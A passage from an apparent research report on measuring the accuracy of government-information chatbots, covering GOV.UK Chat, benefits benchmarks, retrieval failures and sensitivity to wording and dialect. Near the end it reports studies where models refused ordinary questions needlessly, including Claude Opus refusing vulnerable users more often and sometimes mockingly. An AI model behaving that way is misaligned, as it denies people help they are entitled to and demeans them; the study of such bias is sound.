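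But the judge was stricter than the experts overall. It passed only 67 of the 82 criteria that the experts passed. At that rate, a chatbot whose answers satisfied the experts on every point would score about 82%. The judge also passed 7 of the 40 criteria that the experts failed, which raises weak chatbots' scores. The 82% ceiling is rough because the sample is small and all 20 answers came from one model. Still, a chatbot that scores in the seventies on this test may give much better answers than you would expect from the score.

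Automated marking is still useful for comparing two versions of a chatbot, because the automated judge's bias affects both. However, if one version writes longer answers, length alone may raise or lower its marks. For a figure that the public will read, people also need to mark a sample, and the operator should publish how often their marks matched the automated ones.

### Food stamps in four conditions

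The Public Benefits Bench consists of 459 questions covering all 50 states, Guam and the Virgin Islands. Questions about SNAP are hard to answer because states, and in some places counties, set many of the procedures. Policy experts validated the marking criteria, about seven for each question, and a model's score is the share of criteria it meets. Published scores use 230 of the questions.

A test model answers, a second model plays the client, and the judge marks the result. For the study published in June 2026, Vals AI ran 12 models in four conditions, with these average scores:

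| | No web search | Web search |
|---|---|---|
| Single reply | 28.2% | 32.7% |
| Conversation | 52.7% | 58.4% |

None of the four conditions supplied a chosen collection of documents, so the benchmark doesn't measure what RAG over official sources would add. Vals AI names that as a subject for future research. Web search, the nearest substitute, added 4.5 points to single replies and 5.7 to conversations.

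One published conversation suggests how a document collection might help. The simulated client asked how long leftover benefits stay on the payment card after someone in Missouri stops being eligible. Federal rules let a state remove them either after 274 days without any use of the card or 274 days after each payment, and Missouri uses the second option. The model searched, found that the state's policy memos were behind a password, and replied that it couldn't confirm which option applied. It advised the client to plan for the stricter one. That answer was careful, but a chatbot run by the state, with the memos in its collection, could have given the actual rule.

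Conversation raised the score by 24.5 points without web access, far more than search did. Vals AI credits the follow-up questions that a model can ask, comparing them to a caseworker's interview. Such questions would help the parent who asks about free childcare without giving the child's age. However, some of the gain may come from prompting by the simulated client, which has information that a real one lacks. In the Missouri example, its notes list what a good answer should cover, including the state's chosen option and the notice period, and it asks about both after the first reply. Someone who has just lost their benefits wouldn't know to raise either.

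Vals AI has since added newer models, but only with conversation and web search together. On 12 October 2026 Claude Opus 5 led with 76.9%, compared with 68.1% for the best model in June. Each question took about half an hour of computing time and cost $3.95. No public service could make people wait that long, and an app that answers in seconds may do worse.

### GOV.UK Chat's pilots

GOV.UK Chat answers from a chosen collection. The Government Digital Service (GDS) tested it on the public twice before release and gives the results in *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026). In the first pilot, 10,136 people asked 23,838 questions on a web version. In the second, 641 people asked 2,670 questions over four weeks on a test version of the iPhone app.

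Accuracy rose from 76% on the earliest benchmark to 90%. GDS credits both its own data scientists and better underlying models, but doesn't say how much each contributed. An assessor rates an answer as accurate only if it meets all the standards of published GOV.UK content, which is stricter than requiring that it contain nothing false. GDS says the inaccurate answers often addressed only part of the question. The remaining 10% therefore includes both false and incomplete answers. GDS doesn't publish how many there are of each, although a wrong appeal deadline can do much more harm than an unanswered second question.

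Experts and automated tools marked the answers, but GDS doesn't say how many each marked. In October 2025 its test questions and ideal answers were not public, so outsiders couldn't repeat the measurement. GDS also reports that GOV.UK Chat scores higher than widely used AI assistants on questions about government, but gives no figures.

During the web pilot, the chatbot left some questions unanswered because of how people had phrased them, even though GOV.UK guidance covers them. GDS responded by letting the chatbot ask a clarifying question when the original is ambiguous. The chatbot now answers 88% of in-scope questions, meaning those the published guidance should be able to answer.

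The two percentages can be combined if we assume that the 90% describes the answers people received. Of 100 in-scope questions, 88 get an answer. About 79 of those answers are fully accurate (0.88 × 0.90 = 0.79) and 9 are wrong or incomplete. The other 12 questions get no answer. The published figures don't show whether a partial answer counts towards the 88.

Neither figure covers people whose questions were out of scope. GDS reviewed 1,338 in-scope questions from the app pilot, about half of the 2,670 that people asked, and doesn't say whether the rest were out of scope or not reviewed. Some users wanted an adviser who could see their personal records, which GOV.UK Chat can't offer. They may have left without an answer, and the 88% figure wouldn't reflect that.

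An answer took 10.7 seconds on average. GDS chose accuracy over speed, because the latest models were more powerful but slower, and users found the wait acceptable. In a study with 144 people, satisfaction rose when GDS simulated faster replies. Streaming could shorten the wait by displaying the start of an answer while the model writes the rest. But GOV.UK Chat checks the whole reply before the user sees any of it, so GDS would have to redesign those checks to use streaming.

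In the app survey, 73% of respondents found the chatbot useful and 64% were satisfied. Only 45 people responded, so each figure has a margin of error of about 13 or 14 percentage points. Satisfaction is also weak evidence of accuracy, since people can be satisfied with a plausible wrong answer until they receive a penalty for acting on it.

### Since the launch

The Government Digital Service has published no new accuracy figure since the launch. On 14 May 2026 it reported "the same level of performance" as in the recent pilot. Its *Designing GOV.UK Chat for the GOV.UK app* (2026), published in August, still describes the chatbot as experimental and refers to the "small, unavoidable risk of inaccuracy" with AI tools, though an error rate of one answer in ten is hard to call small.

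Outside testers have found errors, mostly on tax. LITRG's *The new GOV.UK chatbot* (2026) reports how the chatbot answered a set of common tax questions. When asked whether someone who gives a house to their sister owes capital gains tax, the chatbot replied that no tax would arise. Tax rules generally treat a gift as a disposal at market value, so the giver could face a large bill.

Another of LITRG's questions shows why answers can be hard to mark. It asked whether someone with a £33,000 pension would have to repay their winter heating payment. The reply began by confidently saying no. That is right if the pension is the person's only income, but the charge applies when total taxable income is over £35,000. Further down, the reply suggested checking and linked to the correct guidance. A marker might pass the reply as a whole, but a pensioner who stopped after the first line could be wrong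 about their tax.

Which?, the British consumer organisation, asked the chatbot about tax on rental income. The chatbot correctly gave the £1,000 tax-free allowance, the reporting limits and the registration deadline. It left out that landlords must choose between the allowance and their actual expenses, and that mortgage interest isn't a simple deductible expense. It also left out the new digital reporting rules for landlords with income above £50,000. When the tester asked about those rules directly, the chatbot explained them in detail, so the collection contained them.

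The same tester asked three times how to reduce inheritance tax and got no answer. GDS might class that question as out of scope because GOV.UK Chat doesn't give advice. If so, the refusals wouldn't lower the 88% answer rate.

LITRG thought that accuracy on tax was lower than 90%, but it published no rate and acknowledged that its sample was much smaller than GDS's. Neither LITRG nor Which? used a random sample of the questions people ask, so their results can't replace the official figure, but they are a reason to break that figure down by subject.

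### What an average hides

Any accuracy figure from a sample has a margin of error. If a share p of n marked answers is accurate, the margin at the usual 95% level is

1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

With p at 0.90 and the 1,338 reviewed answers from the app pilot, the margin is about 1.6 points, so the true rate is probably between 88% and 92%. If only 50 of those answers went to people in one group, the margin for that group is about 8 points, for a range of 82% to 98%. The formula also assumes a random sample of users, and people who volunteer to test an iPhone app are not a random sample.

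A chatbot can have high average accuracy and still serve a few people very poorly. Suppose 5% of answers go to recent migrants, and 70% of those are accurate, compared with 91% for everyone else. The overall figure is 0.05 × 70 + 0.95 × 91, or 90%. Of 1,338 marked answers, about 67 would belong to the migrants, with a margin of error of 11 points around 70%. That sample is large enough to reveal the 21-point gap, but only if evaluators score the group separately. It is too small to distinguish a five-point gap from chance.

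Measuring a chatbot's accuracy for one group of users to within 3 points takes about 384 marked answers. If the group receives 5% of answers, a random sample would have to include nearly 7,700, so seeking out that group's answers takes much less marking. Which? reports that GOV.UK Chat stores conversations separately from users' identities. There is good reason to do this, but it makes a group's answers difficult to find. GDS could instead recruit testers from particular groups, or mark answers by topic, since the topic is clear from the question.

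| Evaluation | By topic | By user group | By language |
|---|---|---|---|
| GOV.UK Chat pilots (Government Digital Service) | Not published | Not published | Not published |
| CitizenQuery-UK (Majithia and colleagues) | Not published, though every question has a topic label | Not published, though every question has an invented asker | English only |
| Public Benefits Bench (Vals AI) | Published for topics and stages of a claim | Not published, except by how a state runs the scheme | Not published |

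The Icelandic test by Einarsson and colleagues also reported some results by subject, but it covered one language and had no real users, so it could not compare groups of users.

Scores for topics with only a few questions can easily mislead. In Vals AI's breakdown, topic scores range from 86.1% for certification periods to 41.2% for denials, but those topics have only two and three questions respectively. The four topics with at least 20 questions all score between 54.8% and 60.3%. Most of the apparent spread could therefore be chance, which weakens Vals AI's conclusion that topic predicts difficulty far better than the stage of a claim does.

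Some topics are proxies for groups of people. The models scored 51.7% on questions about citizenship and immigration status, below their overall average of 58.4%, and Vals AI suggests that recent changes in the law led the models to make errors. There were only six such questions, so more are needed before drawing conclusions about accuracy for immigrants.

CitizenQuery-UK could support a better comparison with little extra work. Each question has an imagined asker with an age group, level of education, household income, digital literacy and home nation, and the marks already exist. Sorting them by asker would show whether models do worse when the asker lives in Wales or has a low income. But because a model invented the askers and wrote their questions, the comparison would provide little evidence of how real people in those groups phrase what they need.

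## Which step causes the wrong answers

An accuracy score shows how many answers are wrong but not which step caused the errors. If the chatbot tells the Eastmark tenant "two months", the three-month rule may be missing from the collection, the retriever may have ranked Westmark's page above it, or the model may have received both pages and used the wrong one. Each fault needs a different repair. For example, a better model won't help if the page is missing.

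Two studies from 2026 seem to reach different conclusions about which step causes wrong answers. Mathur and colleagues improved the retriever for AGORA, the archive of AI policy documents, but the answers got no better. Liu and colleagues tested models that search the web for government information, and traced 72% of the wrong answers to the search.

### Tuning a system on AI policy

The AGORA system finds passages with ColBERT and writes answers with Mistral-7B, a small open model. Mathur and colleagues trained both on AI policy text. For ColBERT, they marked passages as relevant or irrelevant to 127 questions, then paired relevant passages with irrelevant ones to make 8,339 training examples. These trained ColBERT to score the relevant passage in each pair higher. They trained Mistral with direct preference optimisation. The model wrote two answers to each of 2,000 questions, one under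 instructions to be thorough and the other under instructions to be brief. People picked the better answer, and training made answers like it more likely.

The retriever's mean reciprocal rank rose from 0.64 to as much as 0.75. The team tested the answers with 300 questions they wrote from articles on AI Policy Corner, a blog of the Montreal AI Ethics Institute. They scored the answers with RAGAS, a toolkit that uses a language model to grade them.

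| Set-up | Answer accuracy |
|---|---|
| Mistral, no documents | 0.581 |
| Mistral with the untuned retriever | 0.605 |
| Mistral with the tuned retriever | 0.580 |
| Tuned Mistral with the untuned retriever | 0.601 |
| Tuned Mistral with the tuned retriever | 0.559 |
| GPT-5.4, no documents or web access | 0.777 |

With the tuned retriever, Mistral did no better than with no documents, and tuning both parts gave the lowest score. GPT-5.4 scored 17 points higher than the best Mistral set-up.

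The Mistral set-ups' scores differ by at most 4.6 points. If every answer were simply right or wrong, a score of 0.6 on 300 questions would have a margin of error of about 5.5 points. Asking every set-up the same questions narrows that margin, but Mathur and colleagues don't report by how much. The experiment is therefore good evidence that tuning brought no visible gain, but weak evidence that it did harm.

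GPT-5.4's lead is too large to be due to chance, but the blog is public, so some of its articles may have been in the model's training data. Mathur and colleagues didn't give GPT-5.4 the AGORA passages, so the experiment can't show how much searching the archive would improve a strong model's answers.

It is also unclear whether the tuned retriever gave Mistral better passages. Mistral received 20 passages per question, so the number of relevant passages among the 20 matters more than the position of the first one. All three tuned versions did worse than the original by that measure. But the test had only 50 questions and its marking favoured the original, so the drop is weak evidence too.

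Those 50 questions also differed from the 300 used to test the answers. A model wrote the 50, mostly about trends and comparisons, while the 300 came from factual statements in the blog. A rise in the retriever's score therefore needn't come with a rise in the whole system's score.

### When the collection lacks the answer

One of the 300 questions asked which section of the US defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026 creates AI research institutes. AGORA didn't include that act, so the retriever returned acts from earlier years, and the system described the institutes in those acts. Untuned Mistral sometimes presented these institutes as part of the 2026 act. Tuned Mistral didn't make that mistake, a benefit of tuning that the accuracy scores don't show.

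AGORA also lacked documents for the question about South Korea's public sector, and Mistral described other countries' policies as South Korea's. On some other questions with the same kind of gap, Mistral correctly wrote that the passages didn't cover the country and named the countries they did cover.

The chatbot confused Virginia with West Virginia because of a search error. The version of the retriever that made the error had the highest mean reciprocal rank of all the versions. Training made mix-ups between authorities rarer, but mean reciprocal rank depends only on the position of the first relevant passage, so a West Virginia bill in sixth place doesn't lower the score if a relevant passage ranks above it.

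Some answers were wrong even though the prompt contained the right documents. One answer, reviewed by a policy expert, compared Turkey's AI strategy with the EU's AI Act. It began by stating that both sort AI systems into tiers of risk, but further down it stated that the Turkish strategy doesn't mention tiers.

Mathur and colleagues conclude from such cases that stronger retrieval can produce "more confident hallucinations" when the collection lacks the relevant document. This is plausible, since a better retriever finds documents more similar to the missing one, and last year's defence act looks more like an answer than an unrelated law does. But they support the claim only with examples, and didn't count such answers before and after tuning the retriever or measure how confident the answers were.

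Other experiments show that small models are easy to mislead. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026) gave three small models passages containing a planted wrong answer. Of their 2,350 answers, 59.6% repeated the planted one, 36.2% were wrong in some other way and 4.3% were right. With the correct passages, the same models got between 53% and 73% right. Joren and colleagues also found that Google's small Gemma model gave far more wrong answers when the passages didn't contain enough information to answer the question than when it had no passages.

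Larger models can make the opposite error and refuse needlessly. The Gemini model that Einarsson and colleagues tested on the Icelandic archive usually abstained when the articles fell short. *RARE* (Cho and Lee, 2026) found that OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini abstained too much. When it was given incomplete passages for questions it had answered correctly with no documents, it still gave the right answer to only about half of the financial, legal and patent questions and 9.6% of the Wikipedia questions. A missing document can therefore lead to an invented answer or a needless refusal, depending on the model and its instructions.

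### When better search improves answers

Let r be the share of questions for which all the needed passages reach the model. Let h be the model's accuracy on those questions and m its accuracy on the rest. Then

accuracy = r × h + (1 − r) × m

If h and m stay the same, raising r by 10 points raises accuracy by 10 × (h − m) points. For a model that answers 90% of questions correctly with the passages and 20% without them, that is 7 points. For a weak model that answers 65% and 55% correctly, it is 1 point. If the new retriever also brings in closer near-misses that lower the weak model's m from 55% to 53%, raising r from 50% to 60% raises accuracy only from 60% to 60.2%.

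Cho and Lee wrote questions from the US Code, the collected federal law of the United States, and had GPT-5 Mini answer them with passages from nine retrievers in turn. Averaged across the retrievers, all the needed passages were in the top ten for 35% of questions, and 46% of the answers were right, compared with 26% without documents. On questions the model couldn't answer alone, it was right a little over 80% of the time when it had all the passages. If we take 83% for h, the accuracy when all the passages are retrieved, then m, the accuracy when some are missing, comes to about 26%. Each 10-point increase in r, the share of questions with all the passages retrieved, would then add nearly 6 points of accuracy. The real gain might be smaller, because the questions that retrievers miss tend to combine several facts.

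Search was hard on the US Code because its passages resemble one another. The best retriever found everything needed for 41% of the questions, compared with 89% on Wikipedia.

Butler and Butler (2026), in *Legal RAG Bench*, found that better search improved answers much more than changing the language model did. They wrote 100 questions about criminal law in the Australian state of Victoria, and varied the embedding model used for search and the language model in turn. With the best embedding model, 94% of answers were correct, compared with 74% with the weakest. Changing the language model from GPT-5.2 to Gemini 3.1 Pro added 1.6 points. Butler and Butler work for Isaacus, which makes the embedding model that did best. They also worded the questions to share as little vocabulary as possible with the passages, which makes the choice of embedding model matter more.

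Better search also reduced hallucinations in this test, contrary to the Purdue conclusion. The results probably differ because of the collections. Each question in *Legal RAG Bench* came from a passage in the collection, so better search could find the answer where weaker search returned only a similar passage. When the collection doesn't contain the answer, better search can only return a more similar passage that still doesn't answer the question.

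Swapping language models had little effect because GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro are close in ability. Das and colleagues compared models that differ more in ability. With the same keyword search over Luxembourg's civil code, 45.8% of answers from Meta's Llama 3.1 8B contained an unsupported claim, compared with 8.3% from GPT-5. The effect of changing the retriever depended on which errors they counted. On the GDPR, replacing keyword search with embeddings raised the share of GPT-5's answers that contained an unsupported claim from 20.1% to 36.2%, but cut the share with a claim that the evidence contradicted from 10.7% to 5.3%.

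An operator therefore needs a retrieval score that suits the questions users ask. Samuel, Yates and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Relevance*, compared several such scores with the share of required facts that reached the final answer. For complex requests, such as a report on a topic, a score for ranking relevant documents highly had almost no correlation with that share (−0.02 to 0.14, where 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect one). A score that rewards each new fact and discounts repeats did better, at 0.26 to 0.56. Mean reciprocal rank, the score that rose in the Purdue experiment, also does not account for repetition among passages.

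### Ten models searching for government information

CIVI, a test by Liu and colleagues, has 4,097 questions but no fixed document collection. The questions come from 576 government web pages, divided equally among Canada, the United States and Australia, and among federal, state or provincial, and local government. Each question has eight options, one or more of them correct, and a reply counts as correct only if it selects exactly the right set. There are 255 possible sets, so lucky guesses are rare.

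The researchers gave ten models access to Exa, a web search service for software, and let them decide whether to use it. A model could search in up to three rounds and retrieve up to ten pages. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest, at 78.3%, and Claude Haiku 4.5 lowest, at 45.5%.

On a sample of 150 questions, five people averaged 92.7% and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 77.3%. The people were volunteers from the researchers' own networks and could use any search engine for as long as they liked, while the models had a limit of ten pages. The volunteers' score is better evidence of what attentive people can achieve than of how well a parent would do when checking a rule on a phone between other tasks.

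The ten models gained little from a single search. When a program searched for the exact words of the question and put the top three results in the prompt, average accuracy rose by less than 1 point over closed-book answers. The gain was 10 points when the models could write their own queries and search again. The Purdue study also found a small gain from a single search, with one search of AGORA adding only 2.4 points to Mistral's accuracy.

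The gain from repeated search varied widely between models. A search tool added about 23 points for Mistral Large 3, 12 for GPT-5.4 and 5 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Gemini 3 Flash scored about 4 points lower with a search tool than without one, and it used the tool on only 13.5% of questions.

### Rerunning the failures with the right page

To find the cause of each wrong answer, Liu and colleagues asked the model the same question again, with search switched off and the source page in the prompt. If the answer was still wrong, they attributed the failure to misreading. If it was right, they checked the record of the original attempt to see whether the model had searched and, if so, whether the results included the source page.

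On average across the ten models, 34.5% of failures came from not searching and 37.6% from searching without finding the relevant page. Misreading caused 2.3% to 4.8% of failures, depending on the model. In the remaining quarter or so, the page was among the results but the model still answered wrongly.

In one example, GPT-5.4 misread an Australian government page about the Child Care Subsidy. According to the page, families can still get the subsidy for a child at secondary school who needs supervision and is either 13 or under, or 14 to 18 with a disability. GPT-5.4 repeated this rule correctly but then selected the option "aged 13–18 years and needs supervision" and left out the one for children of 13 or under.

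At these rates, every model would score at least 97% if it were given the right page each time, assuming it still got its original right answers right. That is above the human average, and the 33-point gap between the best and worst models would almost disappear. This is strong evidence that finding the page was the main difficulty in this test.

But the reading task was easy. The model had one page, typically of about 1,000 words, and a question written from that page, with the correct options shown. A chatbot has to write out the conditions itself, which gives it more chances to omit one. CIVI also has no questions that need two pages.

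The diagnosis probably overstates the share of failures due to search. If a model found a different official page with the same rule and misread it, the failure counts as not finding the page. When a model didn't search, nobody knows whether a search would have found the page. Some models answered wrongly with the page among their search results but correctly when given the page alone, which suggests that reading is harder in practice than the 2.3–4.8% implies.

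One possible cause is that search tools often show short extracts, and a model can answer from those without opening the page. *Before Reasoning Can Fail* (Roh and Han, 2026) studied this on general-knowledge questions that require several documents. When a program forced the model to read a page before answering, accuracy rose by 15 to 20 points on the attempts where the model would otherwise not have read one.

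### Federal and local questions

Average accuracy on CIVI was 65.6% for federal questions, 62.6% for state and provincial ones and 56.7% for local ones. The 8.9-point drop from federal to local questions is about twice the gap between the best country, the United States (63.4%), and the worst, Canada (59.1%). Someone asking about a city's housing support is therefore more likely to get a wrong answer than someone asking about a federal pension, even in a country where the models do well.

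Liu and colleagues suggest that the models' training text contains less about local government. The models searched more often on local questions, which would partly make up for that. GPT-5.4 searched on 40% of federal questions and 93% of local ones, and scored 1.9 points higher on the local ones. But Claude Haiku 4.5 searched on nearly every question at every level and still scored 22.5 points lower on local questions than on federal ones.

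*LocalBench* (Gao, Xu and Thebault-Spieker, 2025) also found weak local knowledge, using 14,782 questions about 526 American counties. The best of 13 models answered 56.8% of the narrative questions correctly, and none reached 15.5% on the numerical ones. Web search raised accuracy by 13.6% for Gemini and lowered it by 11.4% for the GPT models. These models date from 2025, and many of the questions came from Reddit threads and local news, so the test is a weaker guide to questions about public services than CIVI is. It also has no national questions for comparison.

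### From the open web to a closed collection

The largest difference is that many policy-document chatbots always search. GOV.UK Chat runs its retriever on every question that the router sends for an answer, so the model can't skip the search and the 34.5% category mostly disappears. Those errors would return if an operator let the model decide when to search. The nearest equivalent in a closed system is a router that wrongly turns away an answerable question.

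As in CIVI, a chatbot that searches a closed collection can fail to find the right passage, but the collection may also lack the document with the answer. CIVI couldn't include this second cause because every question had a public web page that answered it. The Purdue error cases show what happens when the document is missing, but neither study shows how often that happens with the questions people ask.

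The poor result from a single search in CIVI may not apply to a chatbot that searches a fixed set of policy documents. CIVI's program searched the entire web and kept three results. When GPT-5 Mini answered questions about the US Code, a single search of a closed collection raised its accuracy by nearly 20 points. Cho and Lee had written the questions from that collection, so the answer was always there. An operator can expect a result between these two, depending on how many of its users' questions its collection covers.

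The local gap could be smaller or larger in a closed collection. A city could build a chatbot from only its own pages, so searches wouldn't return federal pages instead. A national chatbot whose collection leaves out local rules can't find them, however many times it searches. Neither study tested a chatbot run by a local government.

### A repair for each fault

Operators can adapt Liu and colleagues' method to a closed collection by adding two checks. The first is whether the collection contains the answer. The second is whether a passage that the retriever found reached the prompt, because a program may drop it to save space. *A Systems-Level Analysis of Sensitivity, Robustness, and Stability in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) calls this a packing failure and counts it separately from retrieval and generation failures.

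| What the record shows | Fault | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| No document in the collection has the answer | Coverage gap | Add the document, and abstain until then |
| The model answered without searching | Search skipped | Make the search compulsory |
| The passage is in the collection but not in the results | Retrieval | Filter by place and date, rewrite the question, search again |
| The passage is in the results but not in the prompt | Packing | Re-rank, or send more passages |
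| The passage is in the prompt, and the model answers correctly when given it alone | Use of passages | Send fewer near-misses, and check each claim against its source |
| The model answers wrongly even with the passage alone | Misreading | Use a stronger model, rules as code or a person |

In the case of the tenant who read "two months", the operator would find Eastmark's notice rule in the collection but not among the retrieved passages, so the fix is to filter retrieval by place and date.

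Liu and colleagues suggest similar repairs but didn't test them, and one repair can interfere with another. For example, sending more passages helps with packing but adds near-misses. Fixing one fault also reveals others. In Butler and Butler's test, once the best embedding model had removed most of the search failures, the language model's mistakes made up a larger share of the remaining failures.

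### What newer models change

The models in CIVI date from spring 2026 or earlier, and stronger ones have since appeared. The results suggest that newer models could improve by searching more often. GPT-5.4 searched on 70% of questions, compared with 47% for the older GPT-5.2 Chat, and its accuracy was 4.4 points higher. Newer models may also write better queries and so find the right page more often. Misreading was already rare for all ten models, so a stronger model has little room to improve there on single-page questions. It could improve more on questions that combine several pages.

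The Purdue experiment will become outdated sooner. It deliberately used a 7-billion-parameter generator, Mistral, to save resources, and the 17-point gap between Mistral and GPT-5.4 suggests that many of Mistral's errors would disappear with a current model. Comparing a current model's answers with and without the AGORA passages would settle this.

Newer models have also raised the best score on Vals AI's food stamp benchmark since June. But a newer model doesn't close gaps in document coverage. Missouri's policy memos, for example, would still be behind a password.

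## How the user's language and wording change the answer

A user's wording can change a chatbot's answer at two steps. The embedding model converts the question into numbers that the retriever uses to find passages, so rewording the question may change which passages it finds. The language model then receives the question with those passages, and may reply differently if the wording suggests something about the person asking.

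Suppose the tenant in Eastmark reads the landlord's letter and types, "landlord putting rent up loads next month or im out, can he do that??" The program has already filtered the collection by place and date, which leaves Eastmark's four current passages. The scores in this table are invented, and the first column repeats the scores for the more carefully worded question used earlier.

| Passage | "How much notice must my landlord give before putting up my rent?" | "landlord putting rent up loads next month or im out, can he do that??" |
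|---|---|---|
| C: how to challenge a rent increase that seems too high | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| D: the notice period for an increase is three months | 0.76 | 0.64 |
| E: the rule does not cover lodgers who share a kitchen | 0.70 | 0.66 |
| F: notice to end a tenancy | 0.68 | 0.77 |

The user writing from the bus doesn't mention notice, and "im out" moves the message closer to the passage on ending a tenancy. With k set to 3, the model receives passages C, F and E, but not the rule. It may explain how to challenge the increase without mentioning that the landlord has to wait three months.

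### Informal, misspelt and garbled questions

*Out of Style* (Cao, Bhandari and colleagues, 2025) measures how much wording matters, using four sets of general-knowledge questions, two of them taken from real Bing and Google searches. The team had a model rewrite 5,000 questions from each set to be less formal, more polite or harder to read, while keeping the meaning. One informal version of "Who is the author of Dolores Claiborne?" begins with "Hey" and ends with "I'm kinda curious!" A program also introduced errors, either by adding typos to about a fifth of the words or by translating the question into Afrikaans and back. The team then ran the original and altered questions through two embedding retrievers and nine open models.

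Changing the wording of questions reduced Recall@5 by about 15% on average. Translating them into Afrikaans and back reduced it by 19.6%, typos by 18.5% and extra politeness by only 6.5%. The largest fall was 40%, for informal versions of the Bing questions with a retriever called Contriever. These are relative falls, so Contriever's score dropped from 0.25 to about 0.15. The other retriever, ModernBERT, had a 15.6% fall on the same questions, so the choice of retriever matters a great deal.

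With typos, Contriever lost 22% of its recall in the top 5 results but only 12% in the top 100. Most of the passages missing from the top 5 were still in the list, but lower down.

The answers also got worse. The share containing the exact reference answer fell by 16.5% on average, and by 38.9% in the worst case, which involved grammatical errors. Exact matching probably exaggerates the effect of informality, because a chatty question can get a chatty reply that words the answer differently. When GPT-5 mini judged one system's answers, informal wording of the Bing questions lowered the score by 4%, compared with 21% by exact match. However, on the question set with the largest losses, translation into Afrikaans and back still lowered the score by over a third.

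Some of that loss comes from errors made in altering the questions, not from their style. In one example, the translation changed the name of the ship HMS Blankney to "HMS Blankey", and a retriever shouldn't be blamed for failing to find a ship under the wrong name. When people checked a sample of the altered questions, about one in nineteen no longer had the same answer.

On a set of questions about people, places and works, many of them obscure, altered wording reduced accuracy by 22.5% with retrieval and 10.8% without it, which suggests that retrieval is the weaker step. A chatbot that uses retrieval can still be more accurate overall, so the larger loss doesn't mean it should stop. The formula from the previous section gives an estimate of the loss. If the needed passages reach the model for 60% of questions, and the model answers 90% of those correctly and 20% of the rest, accuracy is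 62%. If awkward wording cuts the 60% by 15%, to 51%, accuracy falls to about 56%.

Cao and colleagues' "harder to read" versions of questions are little evidence about people who struggle with reading and writing. One version replaced the film in a question about who stars in it with an "upcoming cinematic production". Someone with limited literacy is more likely to write a short question with words missing, which they didn't test.

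### Dialect and political leaning

Newer retrievers have a similar weakness with dialect. In *Retrieval Sensitivity to Identity Signals in Queries*, Tang, Deas and colleagues (2026) tested keyword search and five embedding models, one of them from OpenAI. Each system had to search 112,165 doctors' replies from a health advice website and find the one written in reply to a given question. The team took 4,999 questions in what they call White Mainstream English and used software to rewrite each one three times with features of African American Language. Many Black Americans speak this variety of English, which has its own grammar and pronunciation.

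All six systems ranked the right reply lower for the rewritten questions, and mean reciprocal rank fell by between 0.023 and 0.051. It would fall by 0.05 if the right reply slipped from first place to second on one question in ten.

The rewriting was clumsy, and one question included the phrase "might can that renal functions be monitored". Tang and colleagues accept that these errors probably inflate the gap, so they also compared 647 questions that a classifier had identified as naturally written in African American Language with 659 in mainstream English. The gap was larger for five of the six systems, reaching up to 0.091, but the two groups of patients also asked about different topics, such as pregnancy and periods. Both tests found worse results for African American Language, and each has a flaw that the other lacks, so a real effect is likely.

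Tang and colleagues also trained a simple classifier on the question embeddings, and it identified the dialect of the rewritten questions almost perfectly. The embeddings, which are numbers meant to represent a question's meaning, therefore also contain information about its dialect.

Retrievers also respond to the political leaning of a question. In one study, a model wrote pairs of questions about 1,000 news stories. Both questions in a pair covered the same aspect of the story, one from the left and one from the right. For a story about a rise in the US minimum wage, one question asked whether it was a fair way to reduce inequality and the other whether it spread job losses unfairly. The retrievers then searched about 17,000 articles, with equal numbers from left-leaning and right-leaning outlets on each story. Every retriever returned more articles that matched the questioner's side.

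The effect was small. The measure is the share of right-leaning articles in the top ten minus the share of left-leaning ones, and it differed by 0.023 to 0.045 between the two groups of questions. Swapping one left-leaning article for a right-leaning one changes the measure by 0.2, so a gap of 0.025 amounts to one swapped article for every eight pairs of questions. A member of the public asking about a tax return would not notice. The effect matters more for an analyst who searches an archive of policy papers with a loaded question, then cites the results as the state of the debate.

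### Repairs for wording

Cao and colleagues tried two additions to the search, using ModernBERT on one of their question sets. The first re-ranked the passages with a cross-encoder. The second, HyDE, had a model write a made-up answer and then searched for passages similar to it.

| Addition | Altered questions | Original questions |
|---|---|---|
| Re-ranking | Recall up 16.6%, answers up 8.5% | Recall up 7.4%, answers up 1.8% |
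| HyDE | Recall up 2.6%, but down 11% after translation into Afrikaans and back | Recall down 5.4% |

Re-ranking is the better choice because it helped most where the search was weakest and did not reduce accuracy on the original questions, though it only narrowed the gap. HyDE is especially risky for policy questions because the answer it makes up may contain last year's benefit rate or another country's rule, and the program would then search for text that resembles that answer.

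A larger model helped with some kinds of wording. On one set, the loss from hard-to-read questions was 22% with the 3-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen model and 16% with the 72-billion-parameter version. The loss from translating questions into Afrikaans and back stayed at about 33%, probably because no model can use a passage that the retriever missed.

Tang and colleagues tried translating the health questions from dialect into standard English, but this helped only the weaker retrievers and left a gap. They therefore think the embedding models themselves need to change. Most operators buy or download an embedding model and can't retrain it, but they can compare several on their own users' questions before choosing one.

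### What the model infers about the person asking

The language model can also treat users differently when no search is involved. In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) tested GPT-4, Claude Opus and Llama 3 8B on 1,817 multiple-choice questions, with and without a short biography in front of each question. Newer models have since replaced all three.

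On questions about common misconceptions, all three models were less accurate when the biography described someone with little formal education or a non-native speaker of English. On school science questions, Claude Opus did significantly worse for less educated users, while GPT-4's drop was small enough to be due to chance. Claude Opus also refused to answer nearly 11% of the questions from less educated non-native speakers, compared with 3.6% when no biography was given. The researchers found condescending or mocking language in 44% of its refusals to less educated users. In one refusal, it told the user that the terminology seemed "outside the scope of your life experiences in your small village".

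The researchers acknowledge that those biographies were caricatures, and few people introduce themselves to a chatbot this way. But a caseworker who types "my client is a cleaner from Romania, left school at 14, limited English" before asking about a benefit gives it a similar biography. Current models may respond differently from those of 2024, which is easy to test.

*Native Design Bias* (Reusens, Borchert and colleagues, 2024) found a milder effect in prompts that people wrote themselves. The study tested five models on over 12,000 prompts from 124 native and non-native speakers of English. On tasks with a correct answer, GPT-4o got 94% right for native speakers and 93% for non-native speakers, and two of the five models showed no significant difference. When the models had to infer the star rating of a food review, the gap reversed, and GPT-4o scored 84% for non-native speakers and 77%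 for native speakers. It tended to rate native speakers' reviews as more positive than the writers meant.

The gap on tasks with a correct answer became significant for all five models when the researchers told the model whether the writer was a native speaker. In these older models, this explicit label seems to have done more harm than the writing itself. But every participant had at least secondary-school English, so the study can't show what happens to people who can write very little English.

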